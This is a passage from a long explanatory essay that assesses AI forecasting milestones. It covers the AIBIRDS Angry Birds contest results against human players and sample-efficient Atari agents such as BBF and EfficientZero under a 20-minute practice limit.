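Astra took about 7.5 seconds per response at its lowest reasoning setting. At that pace it would respond about 80 times in a ten-minute game of StarCraft II, while AlphaStar would observe the game about 1,600 times. Astra did worse with more reasoning, taking nearly 17 seconds per response at the highest setting and completing six tasks. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash responded in under three seconds but completed at most two.

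One remedy is for the model to write a fast program that plays for it. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model start a controller that keeps playing until some event prompts the model again. In one space shooter, GPT-6.1 Sol lost three times, then won with a controller, all within 90 seconds.

Language models can do something similar in the original StarCraft, though not yet very well. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the game. The best model's programs won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. The models' programs get their information from the game's software, so even a much better score wouldn't satisfy the video condition.

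Smaller networks built for playing games are a more promising route. *Game-TARS* (2025) gave its agent keyboard and mouse actions so that it could play any game without a special interface. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to imitate people from video of their games, using a second model to predict the key presses for videos that had no record of them. The network runs on one consumer graphics card and plays simple games competently, but expert play is still a goal. StarCraft II would suit this method unusually well, because a replay contains every command. A lab could turn each of the 971,000 replays that AlphaStar learned from into video without having to predict the player's actions.

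In the latest public demonstration, on 1 December 2026, Tesla and SpaceX streamed an AI called Groktimus playing Diablo IV for three hours. According to *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer* (Imperatrice, 2026), it worked in real time from images of the game, using keyboard and mouse commands. The stream shows that a program can keep pace with live action on a screen, but not how it would do against an expert opponent, because Diablo IV players mostly fight computer-controlled monsters.

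The weak results of general models in League of Legends are poor evidence that the milestone can't be met, because a lab that wanted to meet it would train a dedicated network, as DeepMind did. Within a year, such a lab could probably use today's methods to build a Grandmaster-level program that plays from video. The program would be less certain to win half its games against someone like Serral. Nobody appears to be trying to build one.

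## Angry Birds: new levels and the best human players

In 2016, AI researchers expected the Angry Birds milestone to be among the easiest on the survey's list. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that within six years a top lab could build a program that plays new levels better than the best human players. Researchers had been testing this since 2012 in a contest called AIBIRDS, and no program is known to have finished ahead of all the people it played. Judged only by results, the milestone is therefore unmet. But the milestone is about what a top lab could build, so the answer may also depend on whether the programs lost because the task is hard or because their developers had little time and money.

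### How the contest works

In Angry Birds, the player clears a level by killing all the green pigs, which shelter among blocks of wood, ice and stone. The birds come in a fixed order, and the player chooses the angle and force of each shot and when to tap the screen to set off the bird's special ability. A blue bird splits into three, for example, and a yellow one is good at breaking through wood.

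Jochen Renz of the Australian National University organised the first contest in Sydney. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules of the sixth contest. The program requests screenshots of 840 by 480 pixels from a server running the game and sends back its shots. The organisers supply software that finds the objects in the screenshots and calculates how to hit a chosen target. The program has no access to the game's internal data, so it sees roughly what a person sees.

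In each round, the programs have 30 minutes to play eight levels that no team has seen. They can take the levels in any order and retry them. A program scores on a level only if it kills every pig, and its best score on each level counts. It earns points for damage and for each unused bird. The weaker programs drop out after each round until two are left for the final.

The four best programs then play against people on four more new levels, with ten minutes for all four. The people go first, and each may enter only once. The person or program with the highest total score wins.

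### Results against people

The table gives the results of these matches, with a dash where the published accounts have no figure.

| Year | People who played | Best person | Best program | People ahead of the best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | – | 565,000 | about 530,000 | At least one |
| 2013 | – | – | – | Half |
| 2014 | – | – | – | A third |
| 2015 and 2016 | – | – | – | About an eighth |
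| 2017 | 45 | 178,290 | 73,540 | 44 of 45 |

The winner in 2012, Dengji Zhao, had never played Angry Birds before, according to The Examiner's *In the wild world of Angry Birds man triumphs over machine*. Renz told the newspaper that this was probably the last chance for humans to win.

For a few years he seemed to be nearly right. By 2016 the best program was beating about seven in eight of the people who took part. The organisers then made the levels for the 2017 match much more complex, and the programs did far worse. So the drop doesn't mean the programs had got worse, and we can't tell from the earlier results how they would have done on the harder levels.

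In 2017, the best person scored far higher than the best program. The program, PlanA+, cleared three of the four levels and averaged about 24,500 points on each. The best person, Sebastian Rudolph, must have averaged at least 44,500 points on the levels he cleared, even if he cleared all four. If PlanA+ had cleared the fourth level with its average score, it would still have been about 80,000 points behind him.

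Four levels is a small test, though, and a program's result depended a lot on which levels it got. Eagle's Wing, which had just won the main contest, came third among the programs against people, and PlanA+ had come fourth in the main contest. Similarly, in 2013 a team of undergraduates finished third among the programs but did best against people. The people were "still way better than our software", one of the undergraduates said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Students game the system, train computer to play Angry Birds*.

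The 2017 match seems to be the last one with published scores. In 2018 the team from the University of Bamberg lost the final to Eagle's Wing, and announced in *BamBirds Flying High* that the match against people was next and would be even tougher. Later accounts of the contest don't give the result of that match. In *AI meets Angry Birds* (Renz, Ge and colleagues, July 2019), the organisers were still asking whether AI could surpass people that year.

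The contest ran every year from 2012 to 2019, according to *Using Restart Heuristics to Improve Agent Performance in Angry Birds* (2019). The latest edition with known results was in August 2021. Bamberg's team lost that final too, this time to a modified copy of its own earlier program, and *BamBirds are vice champions* refers to a 2022 edition as still to come. A University of Bamberg page comparing programs lists later versions of its own, numbered 22.0 and 23.0, but a team can release a new version without a contest. Renz now helps organise contests in which language models build Angry Birds levels instead of playing them, according to the page for CoG 2025's *LLMs4PCG Competition*.

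### Why the game is hard for programs

A program has to guess at most of the physics, because the screenshot shows the outlines and materials of the blocks but not their mass or friction. According to *AI Birds* (Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, 2023), if a program misjudges the slingshot's position by more than a few pixels, the bird drops off the sling or the shot doesn't happen at all. BamBirds, the program from Bamberg, where Wolter and Haase work, tracks the path of each bird and uses it to correct its estimates.

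The angle, force and tap time can each take any value within a range, so a program can't list every possible shot the way a chess program lists moves. Renz said in 2012 that a change of ten thousandths of a degree could lead to a completely different result.

Much of the damage comes after the bird has landed, as blocks slide, roll and topple. Wolter and colleagues describe a level in which the player should aim the yellow bird at a piece of wood far from the last pig. The wood holds back a round stone. Once the wood is gone, the stone rolls into explosives, which knock over a row of stone pillars, and the pillars crush the pig. A small error in predicting any of these steps can make the whole plan fail.

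An early shot also changes what the later birds can do. In another level, the player has a blue bird and then a yellow one, and a pig sits behind two wooden pillars. The yellow bird can break through both pillars and hit the pig. The blue bird can break only one, and doing so brings down stones that make the level impossible to clear, so the player should waste the blue bird. A program that looks for the most damaging shot with the current bird will make the wrong first shot every time, unless it remembers that the shot failed before.

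A program has few chances to learn from such failures during the contest. A round in the later stages typically gives it 20 minutes for eight levels, which Wolter and colleagues say is enough for two to five attempts at each. The game runs in a web browser in real time, so teams can't gather data quickly between contests either. DeepMind, by contrast, ran 192,000 StarCraft matches at once while training AlphaStar.

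People have all these problems too, apart from finding the slingshot. But Stephenson and colleagues point out that people are very good at predicting the effects of a push or a fall, and that a child can learn the game in a few minutes. In the 2017 quarter-finals, one level required the player to knock out some wooden supports so that the stone blocks above them fell and exposed the pig. The organisers say people could easily see what to do, but none of the ten programs cleared the level.

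### How the programs choose their shots

Every team gets a simple starting program, the "naive agent", which picks a pig at random, chooses a low or high path at random, and fires, ignoring the blocks in the way. Teams have improved on it in four main ways.

**Rules of thumb.** Eagle's Wing, from the University of Alberta and the retailer Zazzle, won in 2017 and 2018. It has five strategies, such as aiming at an exposed pig, hitting explosives, or attacking the blocks at the bottom of a structure. A model trained on a few practice levels estimates how well each strategy would work with the current bird. Datalab, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, won in 2014 and 2015 with four strategies. Science 2.0 reported that the 2013 winner chose among its tactics based on its previous attempts. Such programs are fast, but they fail when a level needs a trick that their programmers didn't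 think of.

**Simulating the shot.** IHSEV, from an engineering school in Brest, rebuilds the level in a physics simulator, tries many angles and tap times, and chooses the shot that kills the most pigs. It can find solutions that nobody programmed as rules, and it finished second in both 2016 and 2017. But its simulation doesn't quite match the real game, so it sometimes makes very strange shots. Felix Andrews, who entered a simulator in 2012, had the same problem. In 2016 IHSEV outscored BamBirds by 470,940 to 280,390 in the quarter-finals and by 562,820 to 406,200 in the semi-finals, then lost the final by 288,720 to 451,250. Wolter and colleagues think it lost because the levels became more complex in the later rounds, where simulation errors add up. Simulation is also slow, and a study of the 2016 programs found that those with longer computing times tended to score lower, probably because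 they had time for fewer attempts.

BamBirds plans its shots using logic. It turns the screenshot into statements such as "this ice block supports that stone" and "this structure protects that pig", then applies hand-written rules to them, for example that a block will fall if the player destroys whatever supports it. It gives each possible shot a confidence score and lowers the score if a later bird would do the job better, which is a simple form of planning ahead. BamBirds won in 2016 and 2019. Angry-HEX, which combines logical rules with a simulator, came second in 2015.

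Wolter and colleagues tested BamBirds on 131 levels from past contests, with five minutes for each, at least as much time as it gets in the contest. It failed to clear 32 of them, about a quarter, which is a respectable result for a program that began as a student project. A variant that always considered its riskiest shots, instead of only when it had no other options, failed on 36.

**Deep reinforcement learning.** In 2017 AngryBNU, from Beijing Normal University, became the first program in the contest to use deep reinforcement learning. It scored zero in both of its rounds. It played the game's original levels, which it had trained on, fairly well, so it had probably learned little about the game beyond those levels. DQ-Birds, described in *Deep Q-Network for Angry Birds* (Nikonova and Gemrot, 2019), did better using the same basic method as DeepMind's early Atari program. It cleared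 three of eight levels in a quarter-final and finished sixth with 185,869 points, while Eagle's Wing scored 405,260. Wolter and colleagues date this result to 2017, but DQ-Birds wasn't among that year's ten entrants, so Nikonova and Gemrot's date of 2018 must be right.

No program based on deep learning had reached a semi-final by late 2022, according to *Angry AI Birds* (2022), a blog post that seems to reproduce text from the contest's website.

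In 2017 the organisers also ran the programs on 42 levels from the original game that every team had access to in advance. Comparing those scores with the contest results shows how much it matters whether the levels are new.

| Program | Main method | Score on 42 known levels | Place in 2017 contest | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalab | Rules of thumb | 2,007,850 | 7th | – |
| Eagle's Wing | Rules of thumb | 1,838,470 | 1st | 43,830 |
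| PlanA+ | Rules of thumb | 1,576,200 | 4th | 73,540 |
| Angry-HEX | Logic and simulation | 1,534,160 | 3rd | 22,920 |
| Naive agent | Random pig | 1,439,660 | Not entered | – |
| IHSEV | Simulation | 1,429,280 | 2nd | 71,020 |
| AngryBNU | Deep reinforcement learning | 1,382,540 | 10th | – |
| BamBirds | Logical planning | 1,016,880 | 9th | – |

The naive agent scored higher than six of the ten entrants on the known levels, including the one that came second in the contest. Datalab was the best program on the known levels but lost in the quarter-finals. High scores on the original levels, the easiest kind of result to publish, are therefore little evidence of whether the milestone has been met.

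Luck also plays a large part in who wins. Across all four rounds in 2017, IHSEV scored about 69,000 more points than Eagle's Wing, which beat it in the final. The organisers admit that swapping the semi-final and final levels might have produced a different champion. In 2021 the modified copy of BamBirds beat the team's newer version in the final by 257,330 to 168,290, after losing to it by 312,910 to 270,200 in the previous round.

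### Complexity proofs and a benchmark

In *The computational complexity of Angry Birds* (2020), Stephenson, Renz and Ge, who are among the contest's organisers, proved that deciding whether a player can clear a given level is NP-hard, PSPACE-hard or EXPTIME-hard, depending on the version of the game. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the time needed growing extremely fast as the cases get larger, and mathematicians have proved that no such method exists for EXPTIME-hard problems.

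The simplest proof builds levels from parts that behave like the pieces of a logical formula. Clearing the level means finding values that make the formula true, which is a standard NP-hard problem. The EXPTIME result requires the game's physics to include some randomness, which serves as an opponent.

These proofs have little bearing on the milestone. They are about the hardest possible levels at ever larger sizes, while a level in the contest typically takes two to five shots. They also apply to people as much as to machines, since both have to clear the same levels. Chess and Go are EXPTIME-hard too when the board can be of any size, and programs have beaten the best human players at both. To meet the milestone, a program only has to score more than the best people do, even if it can't solve every level.

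A benchmark based on the game gives more direct evidence. In *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2023), Xue, Pinto and colleagues tested people and programs on tasks built around 15 physical situations, such as rolling, bouncing and clearing a path. Each situation has several task templates that a player can solve with the same physical rule. The benchmark can therefore test a program's learning both on new tasks from a template it has practised on and on tasks from templates it has never seen.

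All the programs scored far below the people. Some learning programs did well on new tasks from familiar templates but struggled with unfamiliar templates, even when the same rule would have worked. AngryBNU failed in a similar way in 2017. The milestone is closer to the test on unfamiliar templates, because designers of new levels can combine the blocks however they like. But the benchmark, like the contest, measures only the programs that researchers happened to build.

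### Which levels, and which people?

The contest meets the "new levels" condition because the organisers write or generate the levels for each edition, and no team sees them beforehand. The objects are mostly familiar, since the rules limit them to those in the first 21 levels of the original game plus a few others, such as explosives, black birds and white birds. This is allowed because the survey's wording requires new levels but not new kinds of object.

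The harder problem is that the programs' results depend on how hard the organisers try to design levels that defeat them. Since 2017 the organisers have deliberately included levels that are easy for people and hard for programs, which makes sense for a research contest. They call some of these levels deceptive because the obvious shot leads to failure. On the more ordinary levels of 2015 and 2016, the best program did better than most of the people it faced.

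That is why published judgements of the programs seem to contradict each other. Wolter and colleagues write that programs have not come close to human performance, "let alone defeated average human players". But according to the contest's figures for 2015 and 2016, the winning program beat the average participant. Wolter and colleagues are right about the levels used in 2017, and nobody seems to have published a later comparison on ordinary levels. A judge who takes "new levels of Angry Birds" to mean the sort that the game's publisher might release should think the programs were nearer to the milestone than the 2017 scores suggest, though still short of it.

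The survey also requires the program to beat "the best human players". Renz writes in *AIBIRDS* that this is the contest's goal too, but the match against people never tested it. Stephenson and colleagues describe the human players as people attending the host conference. Rudolph, the best of the 45 in 2017, belongs to a computational logic group in Dresden. TU Dresden reported his win in *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. The contest didn't select human players for skill, though some may have been excellent.

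Testing programs against conference attendees instead of the best players hasn't affected the verdict so far, because a program that loses to attendees would lose to better players too. It would matter if a program won, because beating 45 attendees would show only that it was better than perhaps 98% of AI researchers who like Angry Birds, and a strict judge could still reasonably call the milestone unmet.

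It is also unclear who the best players are. Angry Birds has no professional circuit like StarCraft's. The people with the highest scores on the original levels may have replayed each one hundreds of times, which is a different skill from clearing four unfamiliar levels in ten minutes. The organizers of a fair test would probably have to identify the best players themselves, for example by giving many keen players a set of new levels and inviting the top few to play against the program on another set.

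### Did anybody with enough resources try?

Levermore marked the Angry Birds milestone as unmet in 2023 because nobody had publicly achieved it. When a reader asked why the experts thought the game would be so hard, he replied that they had expected it to be relatively easy. It was surprising that nobody had done it, he said, and he thought this was mostly because no lab had seriously tried.

The list of entrants fits this explanation. The ten programs in 2017 came almost entirely from universities. Students do much of the work on BamBirds through projects and theses, and the undergraduates who came third in 2013 won $500. The computers that ran the programs in 2017 had 8 gigabytes of memory, up from 4 in earlier years. A large lab could still have worked on the game in private, but if it had beaten the best players, it would have had good reason to announce it, as DeepMind did with other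 games.

The organisers, Stephenson and colleagues, called the survey's forecast "a severe underestimation of the challenges", and in 2023 Wolter and colleagues at Bamberg were pessimistic that any program would come close to human performance soon. Both groups know the game far better than most of the survey's respondents did, but their pessimism comes from watching small teams with little data. Nikonova and Gemrot trained DQ-Birds on about 115,000 situations, while Agent57 made more than a billion decisions on each Atari game before it passed the human baseline on most of them. One shot in Angry Birds involves much more than one joystick movement, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is enormous.

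One reader of Levermore's count called the game ideal for reinforcement learning, because the input is simple and the program can easily tell how well each shot went. The main thing missing was practice material. In November 2023, AIhub's *Utilizing generative adversarial networks for stable structure generation in Angry Birds* still named the small number and variety of levels as a core obstacle. A lab could have made more levels, since an unofficial copy of the game already existed and researchers had been running a contest since 2016 for programs that generate levels for it. Stephenson and colleagues suggested using those generators to build a large training set. A lab could have run thousands of copies of the game faster than real time, on millions of levels.

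The remaining difficulty is that a copy's physics differs from the real game's, which is what went wrong for IHSEV. A lab could randomly vary the weights and friction in the copy during training, so that the program learned to work out the real values from its first few shots. Robotics researchers had already used this method to move programs from simulators to real machines. The program would also have some advantages over people, such as exact aim and perfect memory of its earlier shots. People can't predict the chaotic collapse of structures either, so it is a smaller objection than it seems.

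A top lab could therefore probably have met the milestone by 2022 or 2023, but the evidence is weaker than it was for all Atari games. Agent57 had already beaten the testers on 57 Atari games, so only the others were left. In Angry Birds, no program had beaten even the best conference attendee, so the argument that a lab could have done it relies on methods that worked elsewhere. A lab might also have needed a new idea to plan several shots ahead on deceptive levels. Levermore guessed that if labs had started a year earlier, there was a 40–50% chance that they would have achieved two out of four tasks: Angry Birds, half of Atari in 20 minutes, folding laundry and Go on a human number of games. He had spent less than 15 minutes on the estimate and didn't put much weight on it.

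Levermore's verdict on the Angry Birds milestone does not change the experts' score. His cut-off fell half a year before the respondents' 90% date, so he treated their forecast as 50%, which, as with StarCraft, gives a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. If he had waited another six months and still marked it false, the squared error would have been 0.81, which alone would have raised the average over all 32 milestones from 0.21 to about 0.23.

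### What newer models change

No published result from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare a general AI model with people on new Angry Birds levels, so the recent evidence comes from other games. Some of it looks discouraging at first. In Yu's test on League of Legends, for example, even the best model responded too slowly to keep up with the game.

A slow model doesn't have that handicap in Angry Birds, because nothing happens between shots. If a model needs 7.5 seconds to choose each shot and each level has four birds, playing all four levels of the human contest once would take two minutes of thinking out of the ten allowed. The best model in Yu's test took about that long per response. The model would have time for fewer attempts than a quick human player, but it wouldn't be acting on an out-of-date picture. It would still need to judge positions in a screenshot to within a few pixels, but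 it could leave that to ordinary software of the kind the organisers hand out.

Coding agents, which write and test programs on their own, are probably a more direct route. They could write programs like the contest's entries, in which one part finds the objects, another simulates or scores possible shots, and a third chooses which level to try next. An agent could also record a few hundred shots in the real game and adjust its simulator until it matched them. BamBirds already does this on a small scale by correcting its estimates during play.

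Results from other games support this only in part. One model won a space shooter by writing a controller to play for it, but in McPheeters's StarCraft test, the programs that models wrote lost nearly all their games against the strongest ones written by people. However, experts have worked on StarCraft programs for many more years than on Angry Birds programs, and a lab would have a year to work on the problem, while McPheeters allowed an hour.

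These results make it very likely that a top lab could now build a program that beats everyone at an AI conference on new levels, and likely that it could beat the best players anyone could find. The second is less certain because nobody has measured how good those players are.

The survey doesn't seem to have sped up progress on Angry Birds by persuading more people to work on it. A forecast that does this can look more accurate than it was, because the task gets done sooner. Grace noted in 2020 that the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better, which she thought slightly complicated things. But the people who took up the forecast were already working on the game, and they mostly cited it to argue that it was too optimistic. The contest's last known edition ended with two versions of the same university program playing each other.

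## Atari in twenty minutes: how much play that is and what agents do with it

Programs for Angry Birds had too little practice because nobody gave them enough levels. One of the Atari milestones limits practice as part of the task, requiring a machine to beat human novices at half of the games after 20 minutes of play. That is far less than almost any published agent has had.

At 60 frames a second, 20 minutes is 72,000 frames, or 18,000 decisions if the agent chooses an action every four frames. The clause limits only the minutes, so an agent could choose an action on every frame and make 72,000 decisions. But it would learn little from the extra decisions, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

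The question doesn't specify whether the 20 minutes are for each game or for all of them together. A limit for each game is the natural reading, because the survey form compares it with the "hundreds of hours" the deep Q-network needed, and that network trained on each game separately. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the network's training as 200 million frames per game, or about 925 hours.

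| | Play per game | Frames | Decisions | Multiple of 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone | 20 minutes | 72,000 | 18,000 | 1 |
| Atari 100k | 1.85 hours | 400,000 | 100,000 | 5.6 |
| Deep Q-network (2015) | about 925 hours | 200 million | 50 million | about 2,800 |

Researchers who study quick learning mostly use the allowance in the middle row. Their benchmark, Atari 100k, lets an agent make 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) note in *Bigger, Better, Faster* that this is roughly as much practice as the professional tester behind the human baseline had. The benchmark therefore suits a comparison with that tester, but not a test of the milestone, because it gives agents 5.6 times as much practice as the milestone's wording allows.

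### Studying the same frames many times

The deep Q-network stored its recent experience in a replay buffer and learned from random samples of it. It made one update for every four decisions, with 32 stored moments in each update, so it learned from each moment about eight times. The simplest way to learn from less play is to raise the replay ratio, which is the number of updates per decision.

BBF, the agent that Schwarzer and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, makes eight updates per decision. Each update uses 32 moments of play, so BBF trains on each moment about 250 times.

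So much repetition causes trouble. A network that goes over its first few games again and again fits their accidents too closely, and then learns badly from the better games that come later. The estimates can also feed on themselves, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, explain. Suppose an agent fires and scores a point. Training raises its estimate for firing in that picture. The next picture looks nearly the same, so the estimate for firing rises there too. But the agent uses its best estimate for the next picture to calculate the value of the first one, so the first estimate goes up again. In the extreme case, where the agent replays only this one moment, the estimate approaches

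r ÷ (1 − γ)

where r is the reward and γ is the discount. For one point and γ = 0.99, the agent would come to believe that firing is worth 100 points.

BBF deals with heavy replay in several ways:

- **Resets.** Every 40,000 updates, which is every 5,000 decisions, BBF wipes the last layers of its network and moves the layers that process the picture halfway towards random values. It keeps its stored experience, so the fresh network can relearn from everything the agent has seen, good games included.
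- **A shrinking look-ahead.** Just after a reset, BBF adds up ten decisions' worth of recorded rewards before it relies on its own estimate of what follows. Over the next 10,000 updates it cuts this to three. A long look-ahead teaches quickly, but it includes moves that the improved agent would no longer make.
- **A growing horizon.** Over the same period, BBF raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997. Roughly speaking, it first learns about rewards a couple of seconds away and then about rewards 20 seconds away.
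- **A larger network.** BBF has 15 layers, each four times the usual width, and a penalty on large weights. Size didn't help by itself. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, its scores collapsed.

Replaying past experience adds no new rewards to learn from, and in many games rewards are rare. BBF therefore also learns from the screen, which changes constantly. Its network reduces each screen to a compact summary, then uses the current summary and the next few joystick moves to predict the summaries of the screens that follow. These predictions can be checked at every moment, whether or not the agent scores. To predict well, the network has to track whatever moves and whatever the joystick affects, which is also most of what it needs to play.

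This method is called self-predictive representations, or SPR, after an earlier agent that used it. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed the method from BBF, its scores fell substantially.

### Learning a model of the game

An agent can go further and use its predictions to try out moves that it never made. EfficientZero, the agent of Ye and colleagues, does this before every move. It builds on MuZero, and it works roughly as follows:

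1. One network turns the current screen into an internal state.
2. Another predicts the next state and the reward for any joystick move the agent might make.
3. The agent searches by following sequences of moves through these predicted states, going back most often to the promising ones. The move it explored most is its best guess at the right one.
4. The agent trains itself to make the same choice without a search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

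This method didn't work well at first with only 100,000 decisions. Ye and colleagues' own version of MuZero beat the human baseline in five of the 26 games, according to the scores they list. EfficientZero, which makes three changes to MuZero, beat the baseline in 14.

MuZero's model learns only from rewards, outcomes and search results, which provide little information about the game while nothing is being scored. EfficientZero's most important change was to also train the model by comparing each predicted state with the state computed from the real next screen, much as BBF does. Without this comparison, its median human-normalised score over the 26 games fell from 109% to 34%.

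EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next several moves instead of the reward at each move. In Pong, a player who sees the ball heading past the paddle knows that a point is lost but can't say in which frame the score will change. A model that has to predict the exact frame makes mistakes, and they add up over a long search. Without this change, the median score was 55%.

The last change was in how the agent uses old recordings, which show the moves of a weaker player. It calculates the value of a stored moment as

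r₁ + γ · r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ · rₖ + γᵏ · V

where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards that followed in the recording, and V is the result of a new search from the point that the recording reached after k decisions. The older the recording, the smaller k is, so the agent relies less on what it did then and more on what it would do now. Without this correction, the median was 84%.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to robot control. It also changed how the agent estimates the value of past states, averaging over many imagined continuations from the search. The agent did better than DreamerV3, a well-known general agent, on 50 of 66 tasks.

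DreamerV3 belongs to a family of agents that practise inside a learned model of the game, then play without searching ahead before each move. They alternate between playing the real game, training this "world model" to predict the next screen and reward, and practising on games the model generates. They learn their moves from the generated games and use the real ones mainly to improve the model.

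EMERALD, a recent example from *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), compresses each screen into a small grid of codes. It predicts the next screen by filling in a blank grid over a few passes, starting with the codes it can predict most confidently.

A world model's errors grow the longer it runs, because it predicts each screen from its previous prediction. DreamerV3 therefore predicts only 15 decisions ahead, which is one second of play, and Wang and colleagues suspect that even this may be too long. Compressing the screen can also lose small details, such as a ball a few pixels wide. DIAMOND, an agent from 2024, tries to avoid this loss by generating full pictures with the same kind of method as AI image generators.

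### Results after 100,000 decisions

The table covers agents tested on the benchmark, from SimPLe, which was introduced with it, to 2026. The counts of games won come from Schwarzer and colleagues for most agents up to BBF, and from Chen and colleagues for DreamerV3, STORM, DIAMOND and their own agent. The counts for SimPLe and MeanQ-BBF come from comparing their published scores with the human baseline in each game. MeanQ-BBF's mean and median come from the same scores.

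| Agent | Year | How it learns from little play | Games above human baseline, of 26 | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2020 | Practice in a learned model | 2 | 44% | 14% |
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 2019 | Replay | 2 | 35% | 19% |
| SPR | 2021 | Replay and self-prediction | 6 | 62% | 40% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Search in a learned model | 14 | 194% | 109% |
| IRIS | 2023 | Practice in a learned model | 9 | 105% | 29% |
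| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Practice in a learned model | 9 | 112% | 47% |
| SR-SPR | 2023 | Replay, self-prediction, resets | 9 | 127% | 69% |
| BBF | 2023 | The same with a larger network | 12 | 225% | 92% |
| STORM | 2023 | Practice in a learned model | 10 | 127% | 58% |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Practice in a learned model | 11 | 146% | 37% |
| EMERALD | 2025 | Practice in a learned model | – | 134% | 51% |
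| Chen and colleagues' agent | 2026 | Replay with several networks | 14 | 180% | 105% |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | Five copies of BBF | 10 | 200% | 76% |

The milestone is about the share of games won, so the mean score is almost useless for judging it. A few games with very high machine scores dominate the mean. BBF's normalised score in Breakout is almost 13 times the human's, and that game accounts for nearly a quarter of BBF's average over all 26. BBF has a higher mean than EfficientZero but wins fewer games.

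The median is a much better guide. With 26 games, a median above 100% means that the agent beat the human baseline in at least 13 of them. Only EfficientZero and the agent of Chen and colleagues have a median that high. The most games in which any agent in the table beat the human baseline was 14 in 2021 and is still 14 in 2026, though the table doesn't include EfficientZero V2, which the EMERALD paper called the state of the art on the benchmark in 2025.

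Some of these wins are narrow. BBF beat the baseline by about 2% in Chopper Command, 4% in Up'n Down and 6% in Pong. EfficientZero's scores come from three training runs per game, so another set of runs might produce 13 or 15 wins.

Whether an agent outscores humans can also depend on which human score it is compared with. SimPLe averaged 12.8 points in Pong. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) gives this as 112% of human performance, but with the human score that Ye and colleagues use, it is 95%.

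Agents also differ in which games they win. EfficientZero beats the baseline in Asterix, Gopher, Kung-Fu Master and Q*bert, where BBF loses, and BBF beats it in Chopper Command and Kangaroo, where EfficientZero loses. No agent whose scores Schwarzer and colleagues list beats the baseline in Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Battle Zone, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye or Seaquest, though BBF comes close in Bank Heist. In Private Eye, the best of these agents scored 100 points, while the tester scored 69,571. An agent can lose all nine of these games and still win more than half of the 26.

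The newest agent in the table shows how hard further gains have become. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five copies of BBF side by side, each with its own memory, and averaged their estimates so that their errors would partly cancel. They used two updates per decision instead of eight to reduce computation. At that setting, ordinary BBF won nine games and the group of five won ten, using about eight times as much computation. A single network about as large as the five together did worse than ordinary BBF.

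### What is left after 18,000 decisions

No published paper seems to count the games an agent has won after 18,000 decisions. The data exist, since many papers plot scores throughout training. *From Observations to Events* (2026), for example, plots scores for DreamerV3 and several newer agents over all 100,000 decisions the benchmark allows. But researchers compare agents at the end of those 100,000 decisions.

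Schwarzer and colleagues come closest to the milestone's budget. They recommend that groups with little computing power compare agents after 20,000 or 50,000 decisions. They tested a weakened BBF, which made two updates per decision, on a version of the games that repeats the agent's last move a quarter of the time instead of making the one it chose. By 50,000 decisions, or 56 minutes of play, its interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of all runs) had already passed the final scores of IRIS and DreamerV3. Those two agents won nine games each, so BBF was probably winning about that many after 56 minutes.

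A rough calculation can extend this to 20 minutes. Suppose an agent's human-normalised score rises in a straight line from zero, so that after 18% of the practice it has 18% of its final score. To be above 100% at that point, it would need a final score of at least 556%. BBF has four such games:

| Game | BBF's final score | 18% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1,281% | 231% |
| Demon Attack | 725% | 131% |
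| Boxing | 714% | 129% |
| Krull | 621% | 112% |

EfficientZero has two wins, in Breakout and Demon Attack. By the same method, BBF has eight wins at 50,000 decisions, close to the nine that the comparison with IRIS and DreamerV3 suggests.

Real learning curves aren't straight. In some games an agent improves quickly and then levels off, so the calculation gives it too few early wins. In others its score stays flat until it discovers something, so the calculation gives it too many. But an experiment with a similar cut in practice also points to a large drop in wins. The 2020 paper on baselines tested a tuned version of Rainbow, a successor to the deep Q-network. Among 23 of the 26 games, the agent beat the human score in four with 500,000 decisions and in one with 100,000.

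A good agent from this literature would probably beat the professional tester in about four of the 26 games after 20 minutes of play, or roughly 15%, which is well short of half. But the milestone's opponents are novices, so an agent could beat them in a much larger share of games.

The estimate is also for agents that nobody designed for so little play. Schwarzer and colleagues chose BBF's settings for 100,000 decisions. In 18,000, BBF would have reset only three times, and the best reset schedule for such a short run might be quite different. More updates per decision might also help, as they did with the full budget. A lab that aimed at 20 minutes would almost certainly do better than four games, though it isn't clear by how much.

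Testing this would take little computing time. Schwarzer and colleagues report that 40,000 decisions with the weakened BBF take an hour on half of an A100, a graphics processor for data centres. At that rate, five runs of 18,000 decisions on each of the 26 games would take about 30 hours on one A100.

### Does imagined play count?

EfficientZero and the world-model agents predict far more of a game than they play. An agent that explores 50 imagined moves before each real one would make 18,000 real moves and 900,000 imagined ones in 20 minutes. The imagined moves would take about 17 hours to play at normal speed. Whether the agent has kept to the 20-minute limit depends on whether "training play time" includes imagined play.

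The case for counting imagined play is strongest for agents like SimPLe and DreamerV3. They learn to play almost entirely inside their learned model of the game, by making moves and receiving rewards, which in ordinary English is training by playing. Another reason to count it is that a person with 20 minutes can't rehearse for 17 hours.

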